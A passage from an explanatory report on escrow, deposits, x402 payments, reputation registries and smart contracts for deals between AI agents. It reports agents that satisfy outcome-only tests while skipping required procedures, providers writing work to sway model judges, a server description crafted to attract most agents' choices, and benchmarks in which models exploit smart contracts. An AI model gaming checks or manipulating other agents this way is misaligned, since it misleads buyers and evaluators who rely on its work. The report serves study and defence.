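Without a deposit, escrow works if p − q is at least 0.6, where p is the probability that the evaluator catches a breach and q is the probability that it wrongly rejects a good dataset. An evaluator that catches 70% of breaches and wrongly rejects 5% of good datasets is accurate enough.

Even a provider with an empty account can lose the price of 100, because it doesn't need to own the money first. This makes escrow particularly suitable for agents, which may have few assets and short histories.

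Now suppose the evaluator catches only 45% of breaches and still wrongly rejects 5% of good datasets. Without a deposit, the provider expects to earn 35 from delivering and 55 from not delivering, so it breaches. Since p − q is 0.4, F has to be 150, which requires a deposit of 50. The provider then expects 32.5 either way, which is most of the 40 it would earn from delivering if good datasets were never rejected. Any larger deposit makes delivering the better choice.

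A deposit can't fix every escrow. If the same evaluator wrongly rejected 25% of good datasets, the deposit would have to be 200, and an honest provider would expect to lose 75 on a job that earns it 40. If the buyer evaluates the work itself and rejects everything, p and q both equal 1, so no deposit is large enough. A buyer that also collects the forfeited deposit profits even more from a false rejection. *Irrationality, Extortion, or Trusted Third-parties* (Goharshady, 2021) shows that requiring deposits from both sides without an evaluator lets one side extort the other.

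### What escrow costs

Money in escrow can't earn anything elsewhere. At an interest rate of 10% a year, locking up 100 for 30 days costs 100 × 0.10 × 30/365, or about 0.82. A deposit of 50 adds about 0.41. Both are small compared with the 90 in value that the job creates, and they are close to zero if the job takes an hour.

For fast jobs, the tighter limit is how many deposits an agent can cover at once. A provider with 500 in its account can put down deposits of 50 on ten jobs at a time, and a provider with nothing can't take any. Deposits therefore exclude honest newcomers who lack money, along with cheats. Somebody could lend a newcomer the deposit, but the lender would then have to decide whether to trust the newcomer.

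Fees are often larger than the cost of idle money. *ERC-8183 Agentic Commerce*, the documentation of one version of the standard escrow, gives a platform fee of 1% on completed jobs, or 1 in this example. Human marketplaces that hold buyers' money charge more. Goharshady puts Amazon's fees at 6% to 25% of the price, and a fee of 25 would take more than half of the provider's profit. The standard allows a platform fee only when the evaluator accepts the work, so the buyer pays no platform fee on rejected work. However, a platform that chooses the evaluator may then have a reason to prefer acceptance.

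The cost of delay is harder to estimate. The provider spends 60 at the start and isn't paid until the evaluator has finished. Evaluating a purchase that takes a second, such as one weather forecast, could easily take longer and cost more than the service itself.

Mamageishvili and Schlegel (2019), in *Optimal Smart Contracts with Costly Verification*, work out how to balance the cost of checking against the cost of idle money. In their model, delivery costs the seller 1, a check costs c and always reveals the truth, and locking up one unit of money costs δ. First they let only the seller communicate with the contract, which checks a share α of the claims that an item was sent. A seller that hasn't delivered can make the same claim and escape whenever there is no check. So only the payment t that follows a successful check rewards delivery, and the seller has to bear the cost of proving its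 case. This gives α(t − c) ≥ 1, or

t ≥ 1/α + c.

The contract has to hold at least this much in advance. Rarer checks save on checking but require more locked-up money. The total cost is

α(1 − δ)c + δ(1/α + c),

which is lowest at α = √(δ / ((1 − δ)c)), or at α = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

In the dataset job, one unit is the provider's cost of 60. If a check costs 6 and the money stays locked for 30 days at 10% a year, the best policy is to check about 29% of jobs and hold about 215. This costs about 3.5 per job, compared with 6.5 for checking every time. The provider doesn't have to deposit anything, but the buyer has to lock up more than twice the agreed price. Under the terms best for the buyer, the provider receives the whole 215 if the contract checks the work and nothing if it doesn't. After the cost of proof, the provider receives an average of exactly 60, which covers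 its cost. A provider with thousands of small jobs could accept this risk, but one with a single large job probably wouldn't.

The cost falls sharply if the buyer also reports whether the item arrived. The contract then has to check only when the buyer denies receiving it, and with the right payments neither side has a reason to lie. As long as a check costs less than delivery, the buyer needs to lock up only the seller's cost, or very slightly more, and the seller again deposits nothing. For the dataset job this costs about 0.5. If the contract is not allowed to destroy money, it has to check every such dispute and is then very close to an ordinary escrow.

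The seller needs no deposit in this model because the check is never wrong. If the evaluator is unreliable, the seller again needs the deposit of 50 calculated above. Mamageishvili and Schlegel also give a reason to doubt Becker's advice to set penalties as high as possible. The parties to a smart contract must lock up the largest possible penalty in advance, whether or not anyone breaches. A forfeit of 1,200 on the dataset job would need a deposit of 1,100, and locking that up for 30 days would cost an honest provider about 9 of the 40 it would otherwise earn.

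### Paying first with x402

The payment protocol x402, which Coinbase released in May 2025, has no built-in escrow. An agent requests something from a server, such as a weather forecast. The server responds with a price and "402 Payment Required", a long-unused web status code. The agent signs a payment and repeats its request. A facilitator, a company that handles payments for the server, checks the signature and the agent's balance and submits the payment to a blockchain. The server then delivers what the agent requested. The agent usually pays in a stablecoin, a digital currency that tracks the dollar, and needs no account with the seller.

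In its basic form, this payment is final. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026) point out in *Agentic Settlement Protocol* that none of x402's three standard payment schemes has a hold that lapses if the seller fails to deliver. If the buyer in the dataset job pays this way, the provider keeps the 100 even if it doesn't deliver, and only the loss of future business deters it. That risk is tolerable when a forecast costs a cent, but it would be reckless to pay 100 for a dataset this way.

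Sellers can lose money too, although the protocol is supposed to make buyers pay first. Many servers deliver as soon as the facilitator has checked a payment, because waiting for the blockchain to confirm it takes longer. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) tested what can happen between the check and the confirmation.

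| Flaw | Result | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| The signed payment doesn't name the item | A payment for one item unlocked another at the same price in 100 of 100 trials | Ling and colleagues |
| Several requests carry the same payment at once | Two deliveries for one payment in 6% of 50 rounds | Ling and colleagues |
| The server keeps no record of used payments | 248 deliveries for one payment on a live service | Li and colleagues |
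| A service that charges by usage checks the buyer's spending allowance but reserves no money | 50 requests served, 4 paid for | Ling and colleagues |
| The facilitator accepts payments more slowly than the server delivers | 50 requests served, 5 paid for | Ling and colleagues |
| An outsider submits the buyer's payment before the facilitator does | The buyer pays and the server still refuses to deliver | Li and colleagues |

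Only the last of these flaws leaves the buyer paying for nothing. Buyers are also at risk before they pay, when their agents choose a server. Li and colleagues found that a single server with a carefully written description could attract 71.8% of agents' choices in a simulated directory, and an agent that picks a dishonest server has no way to get its money back.

Better software could fix most of this. A server can wait for the payment to settle, record each payment it has used, and require a signature that covers the exact request. Both groups reported their findings to the companies concerned, so some of the results may be out of date. But these fixes only ensure that each delivery has its own payment, not that the server delivered anything worth having.

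Ling and colleagues also prove a limit on usage-based prices that better software can't remove. Many language models produce hidden reasoning before they answer, which costs the seller money but doesn't appear in the output. If the hidden part can be up to Θ times as long as the visible answer, two identical-looking answers can differ in cost by a factor of 1 + Θ. When the price depends only on what the buyer sees, either an honest buyer pays at least √(1 + Θ) times the true cost of a cheap answer, or the seller's cost for an expensive one is at least √(1 + Θ) times what it charges. With Θ = 8, that factor is three. Escrow would guarantee that the money is available but wouldn't establish how much of it the seller had earned.

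### How much agents use it

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports, citing the analytics company Chainalysis, that agents had made more than 138 million x402 payments by October 2026 on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase launched. A separate study, described in EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026), counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents. The study's researchers warned that such totals are little evidence that anyone delivered a service.

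In May 2026, three facilitator companies processed 71% of x402 volume, Ling and colleagues report, and one operator submitted payments for 195 of the 263 active sellers on Base. A fault at that operator could disrupt most of the market, even though the payments run on a shared ledger.

With payments that are small and final, a seller's reputation has to do most of the work of deterring breach. ERC-8004 is a public registry meant to supply it. Agents register an identity there, and customers leave scores. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

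| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents owned by the top 1% of accounts | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Median cost of leaving one score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of these registrations are placeholders, so counting them greatly overstates the number of working agents. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin and Chen, 2026) analyses a larger set of 386,665 identities, but more registrations don't necessarily mean more market activity. Some of the concentration in ownership is harmless, because platforms register agents on behalf of their customers.

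The scores are a more serious problem. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of scores came with no evidence of a payment or a task. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as coordinated when their accounts got their first money from the same source. Accounts with the same funder don't always have the same owner, so this method may somewhat overstate coordination. But some groups' behaviour is hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten perfect scores, and 79 of them were never active again.

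A single perfect score lifts the typical agent's average above 90 out of 100. This costs about a quarter of a cent on Base, while agents with traceable income had received a median of $0.70 and a mean of $16.74 in direct payments. If an agent can replace a damaged record at that price, the threat of damaging it adds almost nothing to F when buyers rely on the plain average. The registry's specification warns against relying on that average and leaves others to build better scores, but no system for judging the reviewers existed when Xiong and colleagues wrote.

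### Escrow on top of x402

Escrow can restore the forfeit without replacing x402. In the Agent Commerce Protocol, developed by Virtuals Protocol, the buyer opens a job and makes an ordinary x402 payment, but the money goes to an escrow contract instead of the provider. The job then goes through essentially the same stages as in *ERC-8183*, and the contract deducts fees for the platform and the evaluator before it pays the provider.

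All of the protocol's jobs on Base share one contract, so a bug in it would endanger the money for every open job. Xiong and colleagues traced 669 customer scores on Base that included the reference number of an x402 payment, and in 668 cases the money had gone to that contract. Very few customers supplied such a number, so this doesn't show that most x402 trade uses escrow.

The arrangement also makes it harder to check a provider's history. The payment into escrow carries no job number, and the contract later pays an address that usually differs from the one in the provider's ERC-8004 registration. An outsider can see the payment but can't reliably tell which agent it was for. The income figures for agents on Base therefore leave out escrow payments.

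A more elaborate design is the Agentic Settlement Protocol, which Mohammadkhani and colleagues published as a draft on 31 August 2026. It is for purchases that people often cancel, such as flights, repairs and freelance work, where the seller already has a booking or order system. It uses an escrow that Coinbase and Shopify introduced in 2025, which can hold a payment, cancel the hold, pay the seller, and refund the buyer afterwards. Buyers can reclaim the money themselves once the hold expires.

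The main difficulty is that the seller's system and the escrow run on different clocks. Suppose the hold expires at noon and the seller issues a ticket at 11:59. By the time the payment request reaches the blockchain, the buyer may have reclaimed the money. The protocol therefore sets an earlier deadline for issuing anything, which leaves enough time before noon to send the request, get it onto the blockchain and allow for clock errors. If the time on the receipt is after that deadline, the contract does not pay the seller. The buyer agrees to these times when it signs the offer, so nobody can change them afterwards.

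An operator, in this case XDC AI, decides when to pay the seller. It relies on a signed receipt stating that the seller's system reported delivery, which doesn't prove that delivery happened. The operator can't send the money wherever it likes, but it can pay the seller too early. The buyer would then have to challenge the payment or ask for a refund.

A refund at that stage depends on money the seller has already received. The operator covers any shortfall, and limits its risk by withholding part of the seller's earnings, delaying payouts or capping the total value of refundable sales. The withheld earnings work like a deposit, except that the seller builds them up from earlier sales. Mohammadkhani and colleagues have not yet measured how the protocol performs in use, so its guarantees rest on their arguments.

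### Whom the parties have to trust

A custodian, a card network and a blockchain escrow can all refund the buyer's 100 if the dataset never arrives. They differ in who could block the refund and in what happens if nobody acts.

| | Custodian | Card with chargebacks | Blockchain escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the money before a dispute | The custodian | Usually the provider | The contract |
| Who settles a dispute | The custodian | The banks and the card network | The evaluator or operator |
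| What both sides have to trust | The custodian's honesty and solvency | The banks' judgement and the network's rules | The code, anyone who can change it, and the evaluator |
| Who gets the money if nobody acts | Depends on the terms | The provider | The buyer, in most of the designs above |

A custodian is the simplest option to use and can apply common sense to an unusual case. It can also steal the money, go bankrupt or favour its larger customers. Goharshady adds that custodians see both sides' personal data and past transactions, and that they must obey the laws of the country they operate in, which may prevent them from serving some customers.

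If the buyer pays by card, it can ask the bank that issued the card to reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback. The provider can respond with evidence, but if the buyer wins, the banks take the payment back. The provider may therefore lose the 100 even after holding it for weeks. If its account is empty by then, its own bank normally bears the loss, so banks screen sellers and sometimes hold back part of their income. This makes the forfeit credible even though the provider has already received the price. But a newly created agent with no legal owner may be unable to get an account, and an honest provider risks losing both the dataset and the price to a buyer that complains falsely.

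Almost anyone can use a blockchain escrow, and no custodian can take the money. The parties still need someone to judge the work, and they must trust the code. CardZero's developer recommended keeping less than $100 in each wallet until outsiders had audited its contracts. The Agent Commerce Protocol's shared escrow is a proxy, a contract that runs code stored elsewhere, and a proxy's administrator can usually replace that code. A stablecoin's issuer can often freeze the coins, too.

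Agents may not have to use the same payment arrangement for every purchase. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) explains that in October 2026 Mastercard introduced a tool for agents that uses x402, a protocol that can carry card payments as well as stablecoins. An agent could then use x402 both to buy a forecast with an irreversible one-cent payment and to buy a dataset with a card payment that its bank can reverse.

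## Smart contracts on a blockchain

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, described smart contracts in the 1990s, more than a decade before the first blockchain. He proposed building the terms of an agreement into the software or hardware that controls the goods, so that breach becomes expensive. He saw the vending machine as a primitive ancestor of the smart contract. It takes coins and releases the product and change by a fixed mechanism, so buyer and seller don't have to trust each other. Its lockbox is secure enough if breaking into it costs more than the money inside is worth.

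Szabo also imagined a car bought on credit. If the owner stops paying, software gives the bank control of the car's keys, which is cheaper than sending somebody to repossess it. He saw that the program would need exceptions, such as not disabling a car while it is travelling at 75 mph on the freeway. A human repossessor would know this without being told, but a programmer has to anticipate each exception and write it into the program.

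### What a blockchain adds

Automating a payment does little by itself to guarantee it. Holden and Malani (2019), in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, point out that a tenant who owes $600 a month can already set up a standing order at a bank. But the tenant can cancel the order, and the bank can make a mistake or favour one side.

On a blockchain, both sides work from the same record because every full participant in the network keeps a copy of the ledger and runs the contracts on it. The provider's agent in the dataset job can therefore check that the buyer's 100 is in place before spending 60.

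No single party can stop the program, either. On Ethereum, a blockchain built for smart contracts, computers called validators take turns adding blocks of transactions, and the others reject any block whose results don't follow from the code. Like the agents, each validator's owner puts up a deposit, in this case in Ethereum's currency, ether, and loses part of it if the validator signs two conflicting versions of the ledger.

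The code also controls the contract's money. Anyone who knows an ordinary account's private key, a secret number used to sign transactions, can spend from that account. A contract's account has no such key, and money leaves it only when the code allows.

Smart contracts are not quite self-executing. A contract does nothing until somebody sends it a transaction, so after a missed deadline someone still has to request the refund. It also can't collect money from an empty account, so a tenant can block an automatic monthly payment by withdrawing the funds. Holden and Malani note that full automation requires the network to control enough of the parties' assets. An AI agent therefore binds itself only to the extent that it locks up money in advance.

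### Sealed offers with commit-and-reveal

Suppose the buyer and the provider haven't agreed on a price. Each names a limit, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's limit is higher. On a public ledger, whoever writes second can read the first limit and adjust its own. A commit-and-reveal contract prevents this with a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. The fingerprint is easy to compute, but nobody can feasibly recover the data from it or find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

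1. **Commit.** Each agent chooses its limit v and a long random number r. It sends the contract the fingerprint H(v, r, its own address) and a deposit.
2. **Reveal.** Once both fingerprints are in, each agent sends v and r. The contract recomputes the fingerprint and rejects any offer that doesn't match.
3. **Settle.** If both offers match, the contract records the price and returns the deposits. If only one agent reveals in time, it receives the other's deposit.

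Without r, the buyer could compute the fingerprint of every price from 0 to 200 and see which one the provider had sent. Including the address stops an agent from copying the other's fingerprint and later its reveal.

The deposit discourages the agent that reveals second from withholding its limit. Say the buyer's limit is 140 and the provider's is 60, which gives a price of 100. If the provider reveals first, the buyer learns that 61 would be enough, and could save 39 by staying silent and offering 61 afterwards. The contract always detects silence, so p = 1, and a deposit of 40 is enough if honest reveals always arrive. If 5% of them get lost, q = 0.05 and the deposit has to be just over 41.

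### A swap between two blockchains

Suppose agent A has bitcoin worth 100 and agent B has 100 in a stablecoin on Ethereum, and they want to trade. If both assets were on one blockchain, a contract could move them in a single transaction that fails completely if any part fails. But Bitcoin and Ethereum can't read each other's ledgers, so the agents use a hash-and-timelock swap.

1. A chooses a secret number s and computes its fingerprint h. It locks its bitcoin so that B can claim it by publishing s within 48 hours. After that, A can take it back.
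2. B checks the lock, copies h, and locks its stablecoins so that A can claim them by publishing s within 24 hours. After that, B can take them back.
3. A claims the stablecoins, which puts s on Ethereum's public ledger.
4. B reads s there and uses it to claim the bitcoin.

If A never publishes s, both get their money back. The deadlines have to differ because if both locks expired after 24 hours, A could claim B's money at the last moment and recover its own bitcoin before B had time to use s.

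The guarantee that both transfers happen or neither does depends on B being able to act. If B's agent crashes for a day after A claims, A can end up with both sums. A also has an advantage because it can watch the price before deciding whether to complete the swap. If the bitcoin rises to 110, A can let the swap lapse, and if the bitcoin falls to 90, A can complete the swap and receive 100. Requiring a deposit that A loses by backing out would reduce this advantage. Shorter deadlines would also reduce it, but they would leave B less time to recover from a fault.

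### Where the code's control ends

The same method can be used to sell a file. The provider sends the dataset in encrypted form and uses the decryption key as the secret s. The buyer locks 100, and the provider can collect it only by publishing the key. Neither side has to go first, and no evaluator takes part.

But the contract checks only that the key matches the fingerprint. The provider collects 100 whether the file decrypts to a clean dataset or to blank rows. A mathematical proof can sometimes establish a property of the hidden file, such as its format, but "well cleaned" is hard to define mathematically.

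Code on a blockchain binds only the assets and records on that blockchain. It can take a deposit of 80 from a provider that breaches, but it can't make the provider do the work. It also has no record of whether the provider did the work unless an oracle, a source of outside information, supplies one. The two contracts above work without anyone's judgement because everything that mattered was already on a ledger, which isn't true of most jobs that agents do for each other.

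### What "cannot be changed" means

Nobody can edit a contract's code once it is on the blockchain, but developers often build in a way around this. With a proxy, such as the Agent Commerce Protocol's shared escrow, whoever controls the upgrade key can replace the code. That may be one person, a group in which, say, three of five members must sign, or token holders who vote. Many contracts also have a pause function that freezes them in an emergency, and a pause that lasts past a deadline can change who gets the money.

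Some projects delay every upgrade by a few days so that users who dislike it can withdraw their funds first. This does little for escrow, because an escrow is meant to stop people from withdrawing early. If the delay is 7 days and the buyer's 100 is locked for 30 days, the buyer can read the new code but can't withdraw before it takes effect.

A contract without an upgrade key or a pause function is much harder to interfere with. A US appeals court recognised this in its November 2024 ruling on Tornado Cash, a service that mixes deposits to hide where payments come from. The court held that the government could not treat the service's unchangeable contracts as property under sanctions law, because nobody could own or control them.

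Even then, the users of a blockchain can agree to change the ledger. In 2016 an attacker used a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million. A month later, most of the network switched to software that moved the money to a contract where investors could reclaim it. A minority kept the original ledger, which became Ethereum Classic. Such a split, called a fork, requires very broad agreement, so nobody will arrange one over a dataset.

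A more ordinary risk is that someone interferes with a single transaction. Whoever assembles a block chooses the order of its transactions. If an agent publishes the answer to a puzzle to collect a reward, a bot can copy the answer and pay to have its own claim placed first. Commit-and-reveal protects against this by keeping the answer hidden until the agent has registered its claim.

Block producers can also leave a transaction out. If a share c of them refuse it and the rest accept, it waits an average of 12/(1 − c) seconds on Ethereum, which adds a block every 12 seconds. When this censorship peaked in late 2022, nearly four fifths of new blocks came through intermediaries that excluded Tornado Cash transactions because of sanctions. That implies an average wait of about a minute, which is harmless when the deadline is a day away. To keep a transaction out permanently, the censors would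 also have to reject blocks from everyone who included it, which takes a majority.

### Fees and waiting times

Using a blockchain was cheap in early December 2026. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation* (2026), a news report from 6 December, listed an Ethereum fee of 0.36 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of computation, with ether at $1,578. At those rates, a simple payment, which uses 21,000 units, cost about 1.2 cents. An escrow job would have cost about 28 cents if it used 500,000 units over its four or five transactions. The same page listed a Bitcoin fee of 1.2 satoshis (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin) per byte, which puts an ordinary payment at under 10 cents.

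These fees rise with demand. At 20 gwei, an ordinary level a few years ago, the escrow job would cost nearly $16 in fees. If the sums in the dataset job are dollars, that is more than a sixth of the $90 that job creates. Even at the December fee, making a payment on Ethereum costs more than a one-cent weather forecast, which is one reason agents make such payments on cheaper networks like Base.

A payment appears on the ledger before it is final. An Ethereum transaction usually enters a block within seconds and becomes final after about 13 to 15 minutes. Validators could reverse it after that only by losing at least a third of all the ether deposited on the network. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, and recipients of large sums commonly wait for six blocks, or about an hour. Base adds a block every two seconds, but Coinbase chooses which transactions go into it. If Coinbase leaves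 out a user's transaction, the user can submit it through Ethereum instead. This may take hours, so deadlines on Base should allow for the delay.

### Binding the parties against renegotiation

A contract can fail because the parties are free to replace it, as happened with the renegotiable option in Yao and colleagues' experiments. Holden and Malani argue that smart contracts can solve this problem, and that courts have never handled it well. In their main example, from Alaska in the early 1900s, a cannery hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 each plus two cents per salmon and shipped them north. On arrival, the fishermen refused to work for less than $100 plus the two cents. The trial court upheld the new deal, but the appeals court threw it out. A court often can't tell whether a higher price is hold-up or a fair response to changed circumstances.

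A penalty for reopening the deal may not hold, even if the parties agree on it in advance. Once somebody triggers it, both sides may prefer to negotiate it away, and courts often refuse to enforce penalties larger than the actual harm. Holden and Malani therefore imagine a machine full of cash that burns the money if its owner breaks the commitment, or if anyone, including a court, tries to switch the machine off. They suggest that a smart contract is a cheap version of this machine.

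In the game that Yao and colleagues used, for example, the buyer has an option to purchase an adapted unit, worth $22,000 to it, for $15,000. Suppose the buyer also locks up $16,000 in a smart contract, which burns the deposit if the buyer lets the option lapse and later acquires the unit anyway. If the unit is adapted, using the option leaves the buyer $7,000 ahead, while letting it lapse and buying at a lower price leaves it at most $6,000 ahead. If the unit is not adapted, the buyer can walk away and recover its deposit, so the seller has to adapt the unit to earn anything. In effect, the deposit makes the option lapse for good, and only contracts with that kind of option led sellers to adapt the unit in those experiments.

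The weak point is detecting side deals. Holden and Malani accept that the machine must be "all-knowing about the parties' accounts", because the parties could otherwise satisfy it with one transaction and undo the deal with another. They propose connecting the contract to all of the parties' accounts. That might work for two companies with a few known bank accounts, but an agent can quickly open a new blockchain account and buy the unit through it. If the contract detects only half of such purchases, the deposit has to exceed $30,000. Holden and Malani also list irreversible transfers to anonymous accounts among a blockchain's advantages, but anonymity also makes side deals easier to hide.

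Courts can undo a smart contract's result without changing its code. A judge can order whoever gained from the contract to pay the money back, or order a stablecoin's issuer to freeze the coins. If somebody has an upgrade key, the judge can also order them to use it. In February 2023 the High Court of England and Wales ordered the company Oasis to help recover funds stolen from Wormhole, a service that moves assets between blockchains. The thief had placed the funds in an arrangement that Oasis's key holders could alter, and the key holders took out roughly $225 million.

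Holden and Malani expect courts to intervene rarely, and mainly where one side had much more bargaining power, because both sides want the penalty when they sign. They also doubt that governments would ban the technology, because banks find it too useful. The two economists made these predictions in 2019, after working as consultants to a blockchain start-up. The predictions are most plausible for agreements between experienced companies. An anonymous agent with no traceable principal is harder for a court to reach, which makes its penalty more certain but leaves its victims without a remedy.

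### Flaws in the code

The attacker who drained The DAO stayed within Ethereum's rules, making withdrawals that the contract's code allowed but its developers had never intended. A flaw like this can let an outsider take both the buyer's payment and the deposit meant to make the provider reliable, even if the buyer and the provider both keep their promises.

AI agents have become good at finding such flaws. In December 2025 Anthropic published SCONE-bench, a test built from 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Together, ten models produced working attacks on 207 of these in simulation. The researchers then gave two of the models 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total, and running GPT-5 on the whole set cost $3,476. In February 2026 OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published another test,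 EVMbench, in which GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at about 70% of the exploitation tasks. GPT-5, released six months earlier, had succeeded at about a third. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what agents could do by December 2026.

Szabo's rule for the vending machine implies that a smart contract should hold less money than it costs to break into. Finding each flaw with GPT-5 cost about $1,700. At that price, a contract that holds $100 isn't worth searching, but one that pools the money of several thousand jobs is. Agents could lower the risk by using a separate contract for each job, but if the contracts are copies of the same code, an attacker who finds one flaw can rob them all. The amount that is safe to keep in a contract falls as models get cheaper and better at finding flaws.

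Defenders can run the same models before they release a contract, when any flaw they find is still easy to fix. If a contract already on the blockchain can't be changed, nobody can fix its flaws, and the people with money in it have to withdraw their money before an attacker takes it.

### Weaknesses in the cryptography

Blockchains also depend on mathematics that contract authors can't check for themselves. An account's owner spends from it by signing with a private key, and everyone else checks the signature against the matching public key. Bitcoin and Ethereum use an elliptic curve to calculate the public key from the private key, which is easy. Anyone who could reverse the calculation could forge signatures, but nobody has publicly shown a feasible way to do so for the curve they use.

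On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. According to the statement, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The statement names no algorithm, so it doesn't establish whether blockchain signatures are safe, a point that The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) makes about the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures.

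Other warnings that week were more specific. Ethereum uses several curves for different purposes:

| Curve | Use | Warnings by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| secp256k1 | Signatures on ordinary payments, also in Bitcoin | No action needed for ordinary Ethereum wallets |
| BLS12-381 | Validators' signatures on blocks | May be within reach of governments |
| BN254 | Proofs used by privacy tools and by some bridges and secondary networks | Insecure against today's computers |

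The first and last of these assessments come from the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports that the foundation considers the Ethereum blockchain itself safe too. The middle one comes from Ethereum's co-founder, Vitalik Buterin, who said that the validators' curve was no longer in a "comfortable security range", according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures* (2026). It is unclear from the labs' statement and these reports whether the warnings concern the same discoveries. But the warnings make some earlier reassurance outdated. On 3 December, Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, had quoted experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

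Anyone who could forge signatures on ordinary payments could attack escrow contracts as well as wallets. A contract has no private key to steal, but it uses signatures to identify the evaluator, the buyer and the holder of the upgrade key. A forger could pose as the evaluator and approve a dataset that was never delivered, or pose as the administrator and replace the contract's code. The locks in commit-and-reveal and in hash-and-timelock swaps are probably safer, because they depend on hash functions, and one of the post-quantum standards that the labs call unaffected is a signature scheme built entirely from hash functions. But agents still have to sign the transactions that use these locks.

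The news reduced the value of bitcoin deposits before anyone forged anything. The Rupture Brief reports that bitcoin fell from about $59,600 on Tuesday 1 December to about $43,200 by Saturday afternoon. A provider that put up bitcoin worth 80 on the Tuesday would have had 58 at stake by then, less than the 60 it gains by not delivering. A deposit in a dollar stablecoin avoids that problem, though it relies on the issuer.

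Replacing the cryptography will take time. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, expects AI-assisted attacks to become a risk in 2027 or 2028, while Ethereum's upgrades are due in mid-2028, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027. A deposit meant to bind an agent for three years would run past all of these dates, while a 30-day escrow can finish long before them.

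Contracts that nobody can change are the hardest to move to new cryptography. Tornado Cash relies on BN254 and no one can replace its code, so the Foundation advised depositors to withdraw their money over the coming weeks. Newer cryptography may also need replacing. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, before any production system depended on it. A contract that has to last for years therefore needs a way to change its cryptography, and whoever controls that change may also be able to alter the agreement.

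## Who or what decides that a promise was kept

An escrow contract pays the provider its 100 for an empty file if the evaluator accepts the file, however sound the contract's code is. In the deterrence condition (p − q)F ≥ g, the contract provides the forfeit F, but the evaluator's verdicts determine p and q. If the evaluator decides by coin toss, p equals q, and no deposit is large enough to satisfy the condition.

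### How checkable the job is

A program can settle some questions by itself, such as whether a file has 10,000 rows in the agreed format. A flight's landing or a parcel's arrival can be measured, but somebody has to supply the measurement. Quality is the hardest to judge. For example, whether a dataset is well cleaned may depend on whether two similar customer records belong to the same person.

The parties can often replace a question of quality with one that is easier to check. Suppose the provider first submits the file's fingerprint, and a person then checks 30 rows drawn at random and rejects the file if any are bad. If the provider left a tenth of the rows uncleaned, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. A careful provider with one bad row in a thousand would be rejected about 3% of the time. The difference between these rates, p − q, is about 0.93, so the price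 alone is a large enough forfeit. The fingerprint has to come first because a provider that knew the rows in advance could clean only those.

| Verifier | What it works from | Typical error | Cost of a verdict | Who could corrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic test | The work and a test program | Passes faults that nobody tested for | Almost nothing | The test's author, or a provider that sees the test early |
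| Data oracle | A website, sensor or other ledger | Wrong or outdated reading | Cents to dollars | The oracle's operator or its source |
| Named evaluator | Whatever the parties submit | Haste or misunderstanding | Minutes of paid time | Either party, with a bribe |
| Model judge | The terms, the work and often the provider's own account | Accepts unsupported claims | Usually cents | A provider that writes for the judge, or whoever sets its prompt |
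| Bonded claim | Evidence from both sides, if anyone objects | False claims that nobody challenges | Almost nothing until a challenge | Anyone who can buy enough votes |

### Automatic tests

A test gives the same result every time, and a smart contract can run a simple one. In the escrow standard by Crapis and colleagues, the evaluator can be a smart contract, such as one that checks a mathematical proof.

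The main weakness of a test is that an agent can pass it while breaking rules it doesn't check. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) scored agents on retail and airline tasks twice, first by outcome alone and then counting only successes in which the agent had followed the required procedure. On the retail tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58%, and a Mistral model's fell from 68% to 16%. An escrow that paid on outcomes alone would have paid the Mistral agent for all of its successes, although it hadn't followed the procedure in about three quarters of them.

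### Data oracles and proofs of usage

A smart contract can't open a web page, so an oracle has to bring it outside facts. The simplest oracle is one company that signs a statement of fact, such as when a flight landed. A contract can also take the median of several reports. With seven reporters, an attacker has to corrupt four to control the result, but this helps little if all seven read the same website.

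Some oracles can prove where their data came from. TLS, the standard web encryption, assures a visitor that a page came from a particular site, but the visitor can't prove this to anyone else, because the visitor shares an encryption key with the site and could have forged the page. A TLS oracle prevents such forgery by splitting the visitor's key between the visitor and a second party until the page has arrived.

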